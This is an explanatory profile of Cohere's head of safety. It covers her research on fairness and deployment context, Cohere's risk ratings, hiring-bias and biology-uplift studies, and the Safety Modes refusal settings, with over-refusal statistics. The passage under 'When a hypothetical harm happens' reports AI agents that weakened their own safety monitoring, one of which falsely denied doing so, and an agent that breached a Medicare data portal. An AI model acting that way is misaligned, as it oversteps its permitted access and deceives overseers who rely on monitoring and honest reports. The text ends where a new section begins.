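# Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant on AI safety at Cohere, a lab that sells to businesses

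## Who Goldfarb-Tarrant is and what Cohere sells

Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant is a computer scientist who leads AI safety at Cohere, a Canadian company that sells large language models to businesses and governments. These models are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own, and ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on them. Her job is to work out what could go wrong with Cohere's models and make it less likely. She has argued publicly that nobody can judge a model's risk without knowing where people will use it, and that current harms deserve attention before hypothetical catastrophes.

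Many academics who study bias in software would say much the same, but Goldfarb-Tarrant has to act on that view at a company that trains and deploys its own models. Chief executive Aidan Gomez wrote in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* in September 2026 that banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries use them.

### Career

Goldfarb-Tarrant's CV, posted in about early 2024, starts with a degree in Ancient Greek from UCLA in 2010, followed by four and a half years in Google's advertising technology business in New York, Tokyo and Shanghai. She then worked on a historic sailing ship in the North Sea, eventually as first mate, teaching teamwork to disadvantaged teenagers. She turned to language research in 2017 with a master's degree at the University of Washington, and began a doctorate at Edinburgh two years later. Her projects in those years included a system that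 extracted reports of livestock disease from text in several languages, to map outbreaks across twelve African countries.

The only evidence that Goldfarb-Tarrant worked on machine translation early in her career is her own recollection. Speaking at Chatham House, the London policy institute, in October 2025, she said she first worked on it around 2010, the year she finished her first degree. At the time, she recalled, the standard tool was the n-gram model, which guesses each word from the handful before it, and colleagues insisted that more text from the internet would fix every weakness. Her CV lists no translation post from that period, only the Google jobs, which included some localisation and language detection, so the translation work may have been a small part of something else. Her later research on translation is better documented. With Costa-jussà, Andrews, Basta and colleagues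 (2024), she helped run a shared exercise for measuring gender bias in translation systems.

Her doctoral research is much better documented and matters more for her later work. In *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024) studied what happens to bias when developers adapt a general language model to a particular job, such as sorting text into categories. Researchers often measured bias in the general model, assuming that a good score there meant a fairer product later. She found that the most common of these measures did not predict how fair the adapted system would be, and she advised researchers to stop using it. Information-theoretic probing, which gauges how easily one can recover an attribute like gender from a model's internal workings, did predict the adapted system's fairness.

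She then studied bias in whole systems. Transferring a model's training from one language to another often made unfairness worse, while adapting it within a single language generally helped. In systems that look up documents before answering a question, she found that the lookup component strongly encoded gender, but the bias in the test results came from the questions or the documents, so a fix to that component would have targeted the wrong part. These results could easily lead a researcher to distrust safety scores for a model on its own.

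She joined Cohere as Head of Safety in May 2023, before finishing her thesis. The latest firm evidence that she still holds the post is the October 2026 programme of the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026*, which lists her under that title. The older biography on her website includes fairness, transfer between languages and causal analysis among her interests, while the one in the programme includes the security of AI agents (models that take actions such as sending emails or changing files) and simulated worlds for them to act in.

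### What Cohere sells

Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez and seven co-authors wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The company's main models are called Command. It also sells search tools and North, a platform where office workers can set up agents connected to their employer's documents and software.

The simplest way for a customer to use Cohere's models is through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send text to a model on a remote computer and receive its answer. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* that Cohere makes money by selling this access. Customers with stricter requirements can run the models on their own premises or in a sealed-off section of a cloud provider's data centre. In an undated statement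 to the US Senate, Cohere advertised this flexibility as setting it apart from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

Cohere also lets people download the weights of some models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Cohere released Command A+ this way in May 2026. According to *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a compressed version needs only two Nvidia H100 processors, so an ordinary company could run it in its own server room.

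This makes the work very different from running a consumer chatbot. The maker of a consumer chatbot controls both the model and the product around it. It writes the instructions, sees how people use the product, and can change it for everyone overnight. Cohere's customers do much of this themselves. They choose the users and the data, and they can write the preamble, which is placed before the user's message and tells the model how to behave (other companies call it a system prompt). CoreWeave, an American cloud company, took 90 days to connect North to its customer support, where the software now collects details from customers, finds technical documents and helps pass problems to engineers. Which mistakes are serious there depends largely on CoreWeave's business.

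Business customers can also find a model too cautious. A bank's fraud team may want a model to explain how a scam works, and a model that refuses because the question sounds criminal is useless to them. Developers use the term "over-refusal" for when a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. To address this, Cohere introduced a setting called Safety Modes in August 2024, which lets customers choose how restrictive the model should be.

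A head of safety has an awkward job when models run outside the company's servers. If a ministry runs a model on its own machines, Cohere may be unable to see the conversations, and once somebody downloads the weights, Cohere cannot take them back. In *Unpacking AI safety for enterprises* (2023), a Cohere guide she wrote with her colleague Maximilian Mozes, Goldfarb-Tarrant suggests tracking how users behave instead of only blocking bad outputs. That is sensible on Cohere's own servers, but customers have to do it on theirs, so Cohere must do much of its own safety work earlier, in training and testing.

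Cohere was growing quickly in 2026. Deutscher, citing CNBC, puts its 2025 revenue at $240 million. According to company figures reported by 凤凰网, annual recurring revenue rose 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, and the number of customers grew twentyfold to 300, including Royal Bank of Canada, Fujitsu and PwC. In late October, Cohere completed the first part of a funding round. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the round aims to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. A year earlier, the company was valued at just under C$10 billion. The investors include the Canadian government, Nvidia and the German retailer Schwarz Group.

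Schwarz Group also backs Aleph Alpha, a German developer of smaller language models for companies and public agencies. Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to combine on 16 September 2026. Cohere said the combined company would keep the Cohere name and have more than 1,000 employees, headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and a research centre in Heidelberg. The deal still needed regulators' approval at signing. The deal's selling point is "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country or company can keep under its own control and laws.

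### Is Cohere a frontier lab?

At Chatham House, Goldfarb-Tarrant mentioned in passing that she works at a "Frontier lab". People use the word "frontier" loosely. Strictly, the frontier is the handful of most capable models in the world at a given moment, and a frontier lab is a company that makes one. Regulators have wanted something they can count, so the EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation used in training to pick out the largest models. Goldfarb-Tarrant called this measure "dumb", arguing that counting steps of arithmetic is a poor guide to danger and that the rule will soon be out of date. In company literature, the word can mean little more than "new and good". Cohere (2025) has it in the title of its safety policy, the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, and has also advertised "frontier" embedding models, which turn documents into numbers for searching and cannot hold a conversation.

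By the strict test, Cohere does not belong with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But it does train its own general-purpose models, while most AI businesses build on somebody else's, and this is probably what Goldfarb-Tarrant had in mind. She did not claim that Cohere's models were the strongest. She told the audience that in business, being "technically the third best" hardly matters if you are much faster and cheaper, because few people will wait fifteen seconds for a brilliant reply to a routine email. She also said that on most days she wished she had more computing power.

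The difference matters for safety as well as sales. Much of the worry about catastrophic risk, meaning very large harm from advanced AI through, say, weapons or systems that escape human control, concerns the most powerful models. A company whose models are a step behind those can more easily treat such risk as somebody else's problem. Whether it is right to do so depends on how dangerous its own models can be.

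### What she has said in public

The record is thin for someone in Goldfarb-Tarrant's position, consisting of one substantial guide, one long public conversation and some smaller things. She says on her website that she started a blog as a master's student, wrote one article and gave up.

The guide dates from 14 November 2023, and Cohere republished it on 5 June 2025. Goldfarb-Tarrant and Mozes sort harms into those to a system's users, those to society from systematic errors, and those caused by bad actors. Most of the text is about fairness. One of its better points is that some harms are invisible in any single answer. If a program writes slightly worse stories about women, a person who reads two of them won't notice, because the pattern shows only across a great many. For the same reason, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Mozes warn against relying on red teaming, in which testers attack a model by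 hand to see what they can make it do.

The guide describes alignment, the other tradition in AI safety, as work on controlling what models produce. It calls this work "speculative" and adds that most of the scientific community remained critical of it. The passage was still there in the 2025 version. The guide ends with the address of Cohere's sales department, so a reader could reasonably wonder how much of this comes from the researcher and how much from the company. Goldfarb-Tarrant has partly answered that. She says she wrote a piece called "7 things to Know about Safety in NLP", and the marketing department rebranded it as an enterprise guide "with no real change in content".

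The event at Chatham House on 2 October 2025 is the fullest source for her views in her own words. She shared the stage with Simon Biggs, a researcher at Anthropic who works on what AI may soon be able to do. She said she was not among those who fear that everyone will die if somebody builds a powerful enough system. She thought the loudest people on either side, the doom-predicting Eliezer Yudkowsky and the sceptic Gary Marcus, were oversimplifying. She compared AI to social media, a not very sophisticated technology that still changed politics and daily life. She thinks the industry handled the release of social media badly.

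Biggs and Goldfarb-Tarrant disagreed most sharply over where progress would come from. Biggs expected more computing power and data to keep improving models, and automation to increase until no task remained. Goldfarb-Tarrant said that this approach was giving much smaller returns than before and that AI would remain unable to do some tasks. She still expected models to improve through smarter training and better ways of checking their output. She also wanted regulation, arguing that competing companies put their resources where the market rewards them, which only partly matches the public good. More than a year of fast progress has passed since that evening, and she has published no comparable account of whether it changed her mind.

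The remaining sources contain only fragments of her views. Alice's *Strengthening Model Safety with Advanced, Multilingual Red Teaming* (2026), a marketing page, quotes her praising Alice, which supplies test data. The page is dated October 2026, but the same quotations appeared earlier under the company's other name, ActiveFence, so they are no guide to her current thinking. They do show that she is concerned about malicious users as well as bias, as she says that nobody fully understands how such people will exploit the technology. Her October 2026 talk at Stanford was titled "The world outside the beaker", with a subtitle about capturing how people and technology interact when studying the safety of language models. The published programme gives no further detail.

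Her papers are more plentiful. The list in ML Anthology's *Goldfarb-Tarrant, Seraphina* includes a 2024 study of the labels that people attach to safety data and another on keeping models safe in many languages. In 2025 she wrote *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* with Alice Schoenauer Sebag, who also works on safety at Cohere, and fourteen others. Such papers are good evidence of the problems she works on but weaker evidence of how she would rank them, since she wrote them with so many other people.

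### Her colleagues at the top of Cohere

Other leaders of the company also steer the conversation away from distant dangers. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, described the priority to the news agency AFP in May 2026 as "ROI over AGI", meaning return on investment ahead of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most tasks. Frosst spoke to trainees at a summer school on AI safety that July. *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026) contrasts future threats with the immediate chance to build up Canada's own technology. Pineau and Frosst talk about present profits and opportunities, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant wants attention for present harms and has not expressed the same commercial optimism.

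Gomez has held his position on AI risk the longest. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, he told the *Guardian* that talk of existential risk was distracting policymakers from more immediate dangers. Kervin (2026) reports in *AI companies need to show their work* that he was still disputing doomsday predictions at a Montreal conference in September 2026. By then his main quarrel was with the larger labs. In his essay that month, he accepts that AI needs guardrails, says he does not play down the risks, and warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are getting better. But he objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing the rules for everyone else, including Cohere.

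## Judging risk by where a model is used

Goldfarb-Tarrant judges a model's risk by both what the model can do and the setting where it is used, which she calls the deployment context. This includes the task, the users, the data the model can reach and the consequences of an error. At Chatham House she said that risks "always have to be situated within a deployment context".

Her example was an airline. A mistake in changing a passenger's ticket is a nuisance, while a mistake in flying the plane could kill everyone on board. The difference in risk comes from the job, so testing the model alone cannot measure it.

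In the guide that Cohere published in 2023, she and Mozes applied the same idea to website moderation and résumé screening. Moderation software does most damage when it wrongly deletes posts by minority users, and screening software when it wrongly rejects good candidates, so no single setting suits both. Inviting a weak candidate to interview matters much less. The guide's three classes of harm also vary with the product. Résumé software can keep one person from getting a job, or fail every immigrant who applies, but it is of little use to a spammer.

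Goldfarb-Tarrant and Mozes also argued that checks on a model do not reliably predict harm in the finished product. Researchers had reduced bias in models before release and found the resulting products no fairer. Others could measure a model's potential for unfairness, but whether that unfairness appeared depended on how developers later adapted the model. Goldfarb-Tarrant's doctoral research also suggested this. The guide therefore recommends testing each product in its actual use. This is hard for Cohere because it often cannot see how its models are used, so its own tests can give customers only limited assurance.

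### How much error a job can take

In October 2025 Goldfarb-Tarrant said the best models succeeded about 70% of the time on the usual tests for AI agents, which involve tasks like changing flights and returning purchases. Her figure was offhand and is now more than a year old. She suggested that nobody in the audience would accept a 30% chance of flying to the wrong city, and she called that a fairly low-risk case compared with Cohere's work in finance and medicine. Machine-learning researchers consider 95% an excellent score, but a patient may not.

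An average score can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Command A, which Cohere released in 2025, completed 45% of the airline tasks in one such test on a single attempt, but the chance of it getting the same task right four times was 29%. An airline that gets the same request every day needs a model that succeeds repeatedly. Goldfarb-Tarrant added that her field has no easy way to separate critical errors from trivial ones, so a wrong destination and a clumsy sentence can count the same.

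Her rule is that people can safely hand over work they can check. If a model summarises fifteen emails, the reader roughly knows what they were about and will probably spot a mistake. She said AI had not changed her work much, because checking an answer usually took her longer than producing it herself. Biggs, the Anthropic researcher on stage with her, said AI made him more than ten times as productive on some tasks. He also thought that a simple piece of code or a human reviewer could often catch the last 5% of errors, making the whole system reliable even if the model was not.

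Both of them relied on somebody being able to see the errors. But a summary can leave out the one email that mattered, and the reader won't know without opening all fifteen.

Criminals can tolerate more errors from AI than businesses can. A fraudster who sends 10,000 fake messages loses almost nothing if 5% are useless, but a hospital with the same failure rate across 10,000 cases would make 500 mistakes with patients. Goldfarb-Tarrant concluded that AI can sometimes advance crime faster than useful business work, and said that people rarely discuss this. This is one of her best points, and it is a problem for Cohere's own risk ratings.

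### Hiring as a worked example

Cohere published those ratings in its 2025 safety framework, which does not name Goldfarb-Tarrant as an author. The framework estimates how likely each harm is to occur in a business and how bad it would be.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood in a business | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising résumés for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
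| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere calls the ratings illustrative and accepts that a consumer chatbot would get different ones. It rates discrimination as likely because there is much research on it, but the amount of research mainly reflects what researchers have chosen to study. It rates malware as unlikely because employers normally control how staff use company software, a reason that concerns the employer rather than the model.

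Researchers can at least measure discrimination in hiring. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, including Goldfarb-Tarrant, describe a method in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025). They took résumés without names and added first names common among Black women, white women, Black men or white men, always with the surname Williams. In some versions they also added clubs, awards and volunteering that hinted at the person's background. The rest of the résumé stayed the same, so any consistent difference between summaries of the résumés had to come from these changes.

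They then had each model summarise every version five times and scored the summaries on reading ease, length, positive tone, subjectivity and regard for the candidate. A separate exercise with human resources staff confirmed that these measures were a reasonable guide to what recruiters prefer. For each measure, a paired t-test compared the original summaries with the altered ones. The bias score is the share of tests that found a significant difference.

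Cohere used this method on Command A and found significant differences in none of the tests for gender and about 1% of those for race. Its smaller model, Command R7B, also scored zero for gender but about 4% for race. These results are good but not unusual. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2 also scored about 1% for race, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero. Because the percentages count tests, a score of 1% does not mean that one candidate in a hundred suffered discrimination. The tests compare averages, so they are good at detecting a consistent bias against a group but can easily miss individual bad summaries that cancel each other out.

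Before writing any summaries, a recruiter's software usually ranks all the résumés against the job advertisement and keeps the best matches, a step called retrieval. A fair summary can't help a candidate whose résumé is dropped at this step. Seshadri and colleagues found much larger problems in retrieval than in the summaries. They took the résumés that made the top five, changed the names to suggest another race or gender, and counted how many dropped out. On average across four models, nearly 46% did. Even with a top hundred, every model lost more than 12%.

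Cohere's retrieval model lost the fewest candidates in this test, and the company has described it as the most robust. But the researchers also measured how evenly the four groups appeared among the top results, and Cohere's model was on average the least even of the four models. White women were the largest group in its top tenth 48% of the time, and Black men 4% of the time. A customer who saw only one of the two measures would get the wrong idea of the model.

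Part of the problem may be that the rankings are fragile. Swapping a name for another from the same group, or adding a few typos, sometimes changed the rankings about as much as changing the candidate's apparent race or gender. That makes it harder to attribute the changes to prejudice, but a candidate can still lose an interview because of them.

The hiring study is the best evidence for Goldfarb-Tarrant's approach, because nobody could have found the larger problem by testing the summarising model alone. It also suggests that Cohere's table needs another row, since the company rated the risk from summaries, which turned out to be the smaller problem.

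### Setting catastrophe aside

Goldfarb-Tarrant has said much less about why she gives catastrophic risk a low priority. At Chatham House she said of those who fear catastrophe, "I am not in that camp of people". She later explained that she came from business deployments and worried about problems "literally occurring right now". She disliked the political pressure that had made discrimination and misinformation unfashionable subjects for government safety institutes, but she welcomed the attention to current problems, such as cybercrime, that came with the institutes' move from "safety" to "security".

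This explains where she puts her effort. It is not an argument that a catastrophe is unlikely, and she gave no estimate of the chances.

In its framework, Cohere argues that studies of catastrophic risk often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen, or a developed way to test it. It says research on biological weapons looks at access to information but neglects the later steps, and does not systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", while other developers set capability thresholds for dangers that have not yet appeared.

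This approach works poorly for rare disasters because there are so few to observe. If a company has watched 1,000 independent deployments without a disaster, the usual statistical rule of thumb is that the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). That rate would be tolerable if the harm were a badly written email, but appalling if it were an epidemic. The risk from a new ability is even harder to estimate, because earlier deployments of weaker models provide little evidence about it. Cohere's table also has no rule for weighing a likely, serious harm against an unlikely, terrible one, so the company has to set those priorities some other way.

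Downloadable weights add to the problem, because Cohere's low rating for malware depends on an employer's controls, and a criminal who downloads a model has no employer watching. He also has the tolerance for failure that Goldfarb-Tarrant described. Cohere does test its models without a preamble, to see how they behave outside its control. In those tests, Command A's rate of safe answers averaged 70.4% across five kinds of harmful content, which included violence and child sexual exploitation but not malware. Risk can still be judged by where a model is used, but anyone with suitable hardware can now use it, which makes a low rating difficult to defend.

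### Whether the biology studies are still immature

Cohere cites *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), for its complaint about biology. Frosst is a co-author, but Goldfarb-Tarrant is not. The paper reviews four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. One had no comparison group using only the internet. The RAND Corporation (45 participants) and OpenAI (100 participants) found no significant benefit over the internet, while Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" without giving full details.

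So three of the four made the comparison that Cohere says is missing, although none was large. The other half of the complaint was stronger, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that linked a model's advice to those later steps.

A much better experiment was published in February 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared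 with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group tended to get further through the steps, however. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

That result supports Cohere's scepticism, at least for beginners using 2025 models. It also shows why high test scores are not enough to judge risk. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

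This reassurance may not last. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was holding people back in 2025, better models could remove part of the obstacle even if novices' laboratory skills stay the same. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

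AI already helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The AI models often did better on their own than with a beginner's help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also contrasts strong gains in digital work with weak ones in the laboratory.

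None of this gives the chance of an attack. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, asks how far such tests are from measuring real danger, so Cohere's complaint is still unresolved. But the studies are now mature enough that a company cannot leave them out of its assessment. There is also some evidence from actual use. In *Anthropic report* (2026), Gounder describes five cases in which scientists, unlike the beginners in the laboratory trial, used Anthropic's Claude for worrying biological research and the company blocked them. These cases are observable today, though they do not prove that a weapons programme existed.

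### The argument with Biggs

How seriously to take future dangers depends partly on how fast models will improve. Biggs said that "the scaling laws will continue", and Goldfarb-Tarrant objected that the returns were shrinking. They could both be right. A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources used in training and a model's error. In a typical version, error is proportional to computing power raised to a small negative exponent. If the exponent is −0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and the next 11% cut needs ten times as much again. The law can therefore hold while each improvement becomes more expensive.

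The 2026 results favor Biggs on the pace of progress. In November, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend on an index that combines many tests. Google DeepMind credited its Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score partly to more computing power, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Goldfarb-Tarrant's bet on smarter methods also has some support. METR's November assessment of Anthropic found that the recent acceleration there probably came mostly from AI helping with research.

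They also disagreed about whether all tasks would be automated. Goldfarb-Tarrant expected limits because of how language models are designed. She argued that language is a matter of probabilities, so a model will always confuse one person with another some of the time. She also argued that people remain unusually good at applying their skills in new situations.

The best recent evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the same month as the Chatham House event, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is still less than half the projects, but anyone who had treated the 2025 failures as a lasting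 limit would have been wrong about many of them. Her 70% figure for airline tasks should not be used to judge current models.

### When a hypothetical harm happens

Goldfarb-Tarrant prioritises present problems over hypothetical ones, but some problems with AI agents that were once hypothetical became present in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this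 might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

A supporter of Goldfarb-Tarrant could fairly answer that these incidents were a matter of deployment context, since the damage an agent can do depends on which systems it can reach and who is watching it. In 2025, Cohere had also listed "excessive agency" among the ordinary risks of deployment. But in the same document it put "autonomy" among the catastrophic risks whose study it considered immature, and an agent that switches off its own monitoring fits both categories.

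The incidents caused far less harm than the disasters that worry Yudkowsky, and they do not show that such disasters are coming. But they illustrate how quickly a speculative problem can become an everyday one for a company that sells agents, as Cohere does with North. Anyone who waits for a harm to become observable is also relying on somebody to report it promptly, and the Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September.

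## How Safety Modes let a business adjust a model's limits

A journalist editing a report on a murder trial needs a model that will discuss violence, but a phone company's customer service bot doesn't need to discuss it. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on the model of that name, uses much the same contrast to explain why one set of limits won't suit every customer. The contrast is a small example of Goldfarb-Tarrant's argument about deployment context, and Safety Modes are Cohere's attempt to turn that argument into a setting.

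Cohere launched Safety Modes as a test feature at the end of August 2024. The company said in *Command models get an August refresh* (2024) that earlier guardrails had been "reactive and binary", and that customers often struggled to define what safe use meant for them. Cohere therefore wrote two definitions and let customers pick one.

It is unclear how much of this was Goldfarb-Tarrant's work. The launch post, Cohere's *Introducing Safety Modes* (2024), credits only "Multiple Authors", and Cohere lists it on the author page of Elaine Gao, a product manager. The Command A report names Goldfarb-Tarrant as an author, alongside more than 200 colleagues in alphabetical order. Its safety section cites two papers she co-wrote, so her research clearly influenced it, but the section's claims are Cohere's, and nothing shows that she wrote any particular sentence.

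### One question in two modes

The documentation, Cohere's *Safety Modes*, uses a grisly example: "Explain in gory detail how people died of the plague."

A customer's software sends this question to Cohere's API along with a parameter, or named setting, called `safety_mode`. The customer's developer has set it to either `STRICT` or `CONTEXTUAL`. Cohere's system adds the matching safety instruction to the preamble, ahead of the question, and the model reads the preamble and question as one piece of text. Both modes use the same model and differ only in this instruction.

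In strict mode, the instruction tells the model to reject requests for content about violence, hate, misinformation or sex. The model must also avoid profanity and give no instructions for "regulated, controlled or illegal activities". In Cohere's sample answer to the plague question, the model refuses and explains that gruesome details may cause distress.

Contextual mode is the default. Its instruction allows information and creative writing on the same four subjects, but nothing that "could directly or indirectly lead to harmful outcomes". In this mode, the sample answer names the bacterium, explains how fleas on rats carried it, and begins to describe how people suffered and died, which is the kind of detail a history teacher would want.

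Both instructions could cause problems if a model follows them literally. Lending money and dispensing medicine are regulated activities, so strict mode could hinder work at a bank or a pharmacy. An explanation of how a scam works could indirectly help a scammer, so even contextual mode might keep the bank's fraud team from getting one. The model presumably follows them less literally than that, but a customer can't use the parameter to edit the instructions' wording.

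For older models, both sets of instructions told the model to refuse to generate lottery numbers and to send anyone who wanted medical, legal or financial advice to a professional. Cohere dropped these rules for Command R7B and Command A.

### What stays fixed

No Safety Mode removes the core protections. Cohere's only example is content that endangers children, and both instructions require the model to reject requests for child sexual abuse material. The documentation lists Command A+ among the models with these protections.

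The technical report uses a similar name, "Core Safety behaviour", for something broader that covers violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, and sexual content. By default, Command A should give factual information about these subjects without encouraging or enabling harm. A customer can adjust much of this, since contextual mode also permits sexual content and strict mode blocks all five subjects. Neither published instruction names self-harm, so on that subject the customer depends on the model's training or on how it interprets more general words such as "violence" and "harmful".

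"Fixed" means that customers cannot turn these protections off, not that they always work. In tests without a preamble, Command A gave safe answers to 87.5% of the prompts about child sexual exploitation.

### Teaching a model when to refuse

An instruction in the preamble works only if the model has learned to follow it. Cohere trained Command A on a wide variety of artificial preambles, with rules such as always answering in French or never using a certain word. It also trained a separate version of the model to specialise in safety.

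Training a model to refuse some requests can make it refuse too many. If every training example containing the word "kill" ends in a refusal, the model may also refuse to help someone kill a frozen computer program. Cohere therefore split its safety data into requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. The second group included factual questions about sensitive subjects and harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones in vocabulary and structure.

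Cohere then trained the model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with good answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. Preference tuning uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. Cohere did this "offline", meaning it collected the answers beforehand. Supervised fine-tuning was more effective at making the model safe, while preference tuning was crucial for limiting over-refusal.

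The safety specialist's second stage of training combined supervised training on examples that taught safety with preference training on pairs of answers that taught helpfulness. Each part had its own loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour, and training reduced the sum of the two, weighted equally. For the preference part, Cohere chose Identity Preference Optimisation, which aims for a set margin between the better and worse answers instead of pushing them ever further apart. Direct Preference Optimisation, another common method, did about as well. A third method, SLiC, gave a worse balance between refusing too much and too little.

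Cohere averaged the weights of this specialist with those of five others, including ones for code and mathematics. A final "polishing" stage then trained the combined model on highly rated answers and further preferences. Cohere found that polishing improved the model's ability to answer safely and helpfully more than any other step. The work on the specialist therefore seems less decisive, and a later change to the model's general style could also change how it refuses.

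Refusals are hard to control. Cohere wanted Command A to refuse unsafe requests without apologising, but the sample refusal in its documentation begins "I'm sorry". Cohere wanted to avoid apologies because they are a common quirk of training data, as Goldfarb-Tarrant had discussed in research with a colleague.

### How well the modes worked in 2025

Cohere tested each mode with two sets of prompts, one that the model should always answer and one that it should always refuse. Accuracy is the mean of the two success rates. Cohere gave other companies' models the same safety instructions, and Cohere reported these results:

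| Model | Accuracy, contextual | Accuracy, strict | Harmless prompts refused, contextual | Harmless prompts refused, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 75.4% | 87.5% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.5% | 89.6% | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 86.9% | 21.3% | 10.4% |
| Mistral Large | 70.6% | 81.1% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.2% | 78.3% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.9% | 67.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |

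The average doesn't show how often a model missed a harmful prompt, but this can be calculated. In contextual mode, Command A answered 91.7% of the harmless prompts, so to average 75.4% it must have refused only about 59% of the prompts it should have refused. The same calculation gives about 85% in strict mode. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gives about 75% in contextual mode and 90% in strict mode.

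Contextual mode, the default, let through roughly two in five of the requests that Cohere thought the model should refuse. Contextual mode is harder to get right because the model must distinguish a question about violence from a request for help with it, while in strict mode it can refuse both. The size of the gap still matters to a business choosing between the modes.

Cohere emphasised that Command A was on the "Pareto frontier" in both modes, meaning that no model in the comparison beat it on one kind of error without doing worse on the other. In strict mode, Command A met that standard only narrowly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more of the harmful prompts, but it wrongly refused 10.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 10.2% for Command A. In contextual mode, Cohere did not count Claude as a relevant competitor, arguing that different companies aim for different markets and behaviour.

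The test was biased both for and against Command A. Its rivals had not been trained on Cohere's instructions, which probably helped Command A. But Cohere had built the set of harmless prompts by looking for mistakes in one of its own earlier models, which made those prompts especially hard for the Command family.

Cohere also measured over-refusal with no safety instruction. On XSTest, a public set of prompts for testing over-refusal, Command A refused 1.1% of the harmless requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6%. On Cohere's internal set, Command A refused more often than Claude, at 7.1% compared with 4.1%. Cohere considered XSTest no longer hard enough to distinguish good models, so the internal result deserves more attention.

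The result is unflattering because the internal set came from attacks on Command R+ Refresh, Command A's predecessor, yet that model refused only 5.3% of the prompts. Command A was far better at avoiding unsafe answers, and that improvement probably brought some extra caution. Cohere has good reason to care about over-refusal, because it can also be unfair. In its safety framework, Cohere gives the example of a model that more often refuses to summarise résumés written in languages other than English.

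All these comparisons are now out of date, because the rival models are from 2024 or early 2025 and Cohere released Command A+ in May 2026. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports a score of 85% on a test of customer support for a telecommunications company, up from 37% for Command A Reasoning, as well as gains in coding and languages. Neither that document nor the model card from Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, gives results for safety or over-refusal. Cohere lists Safety Modes among the model's features, but a customer cannot tell from these documents whether Command A+ follows them better than Command A did.

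### Documents and agents

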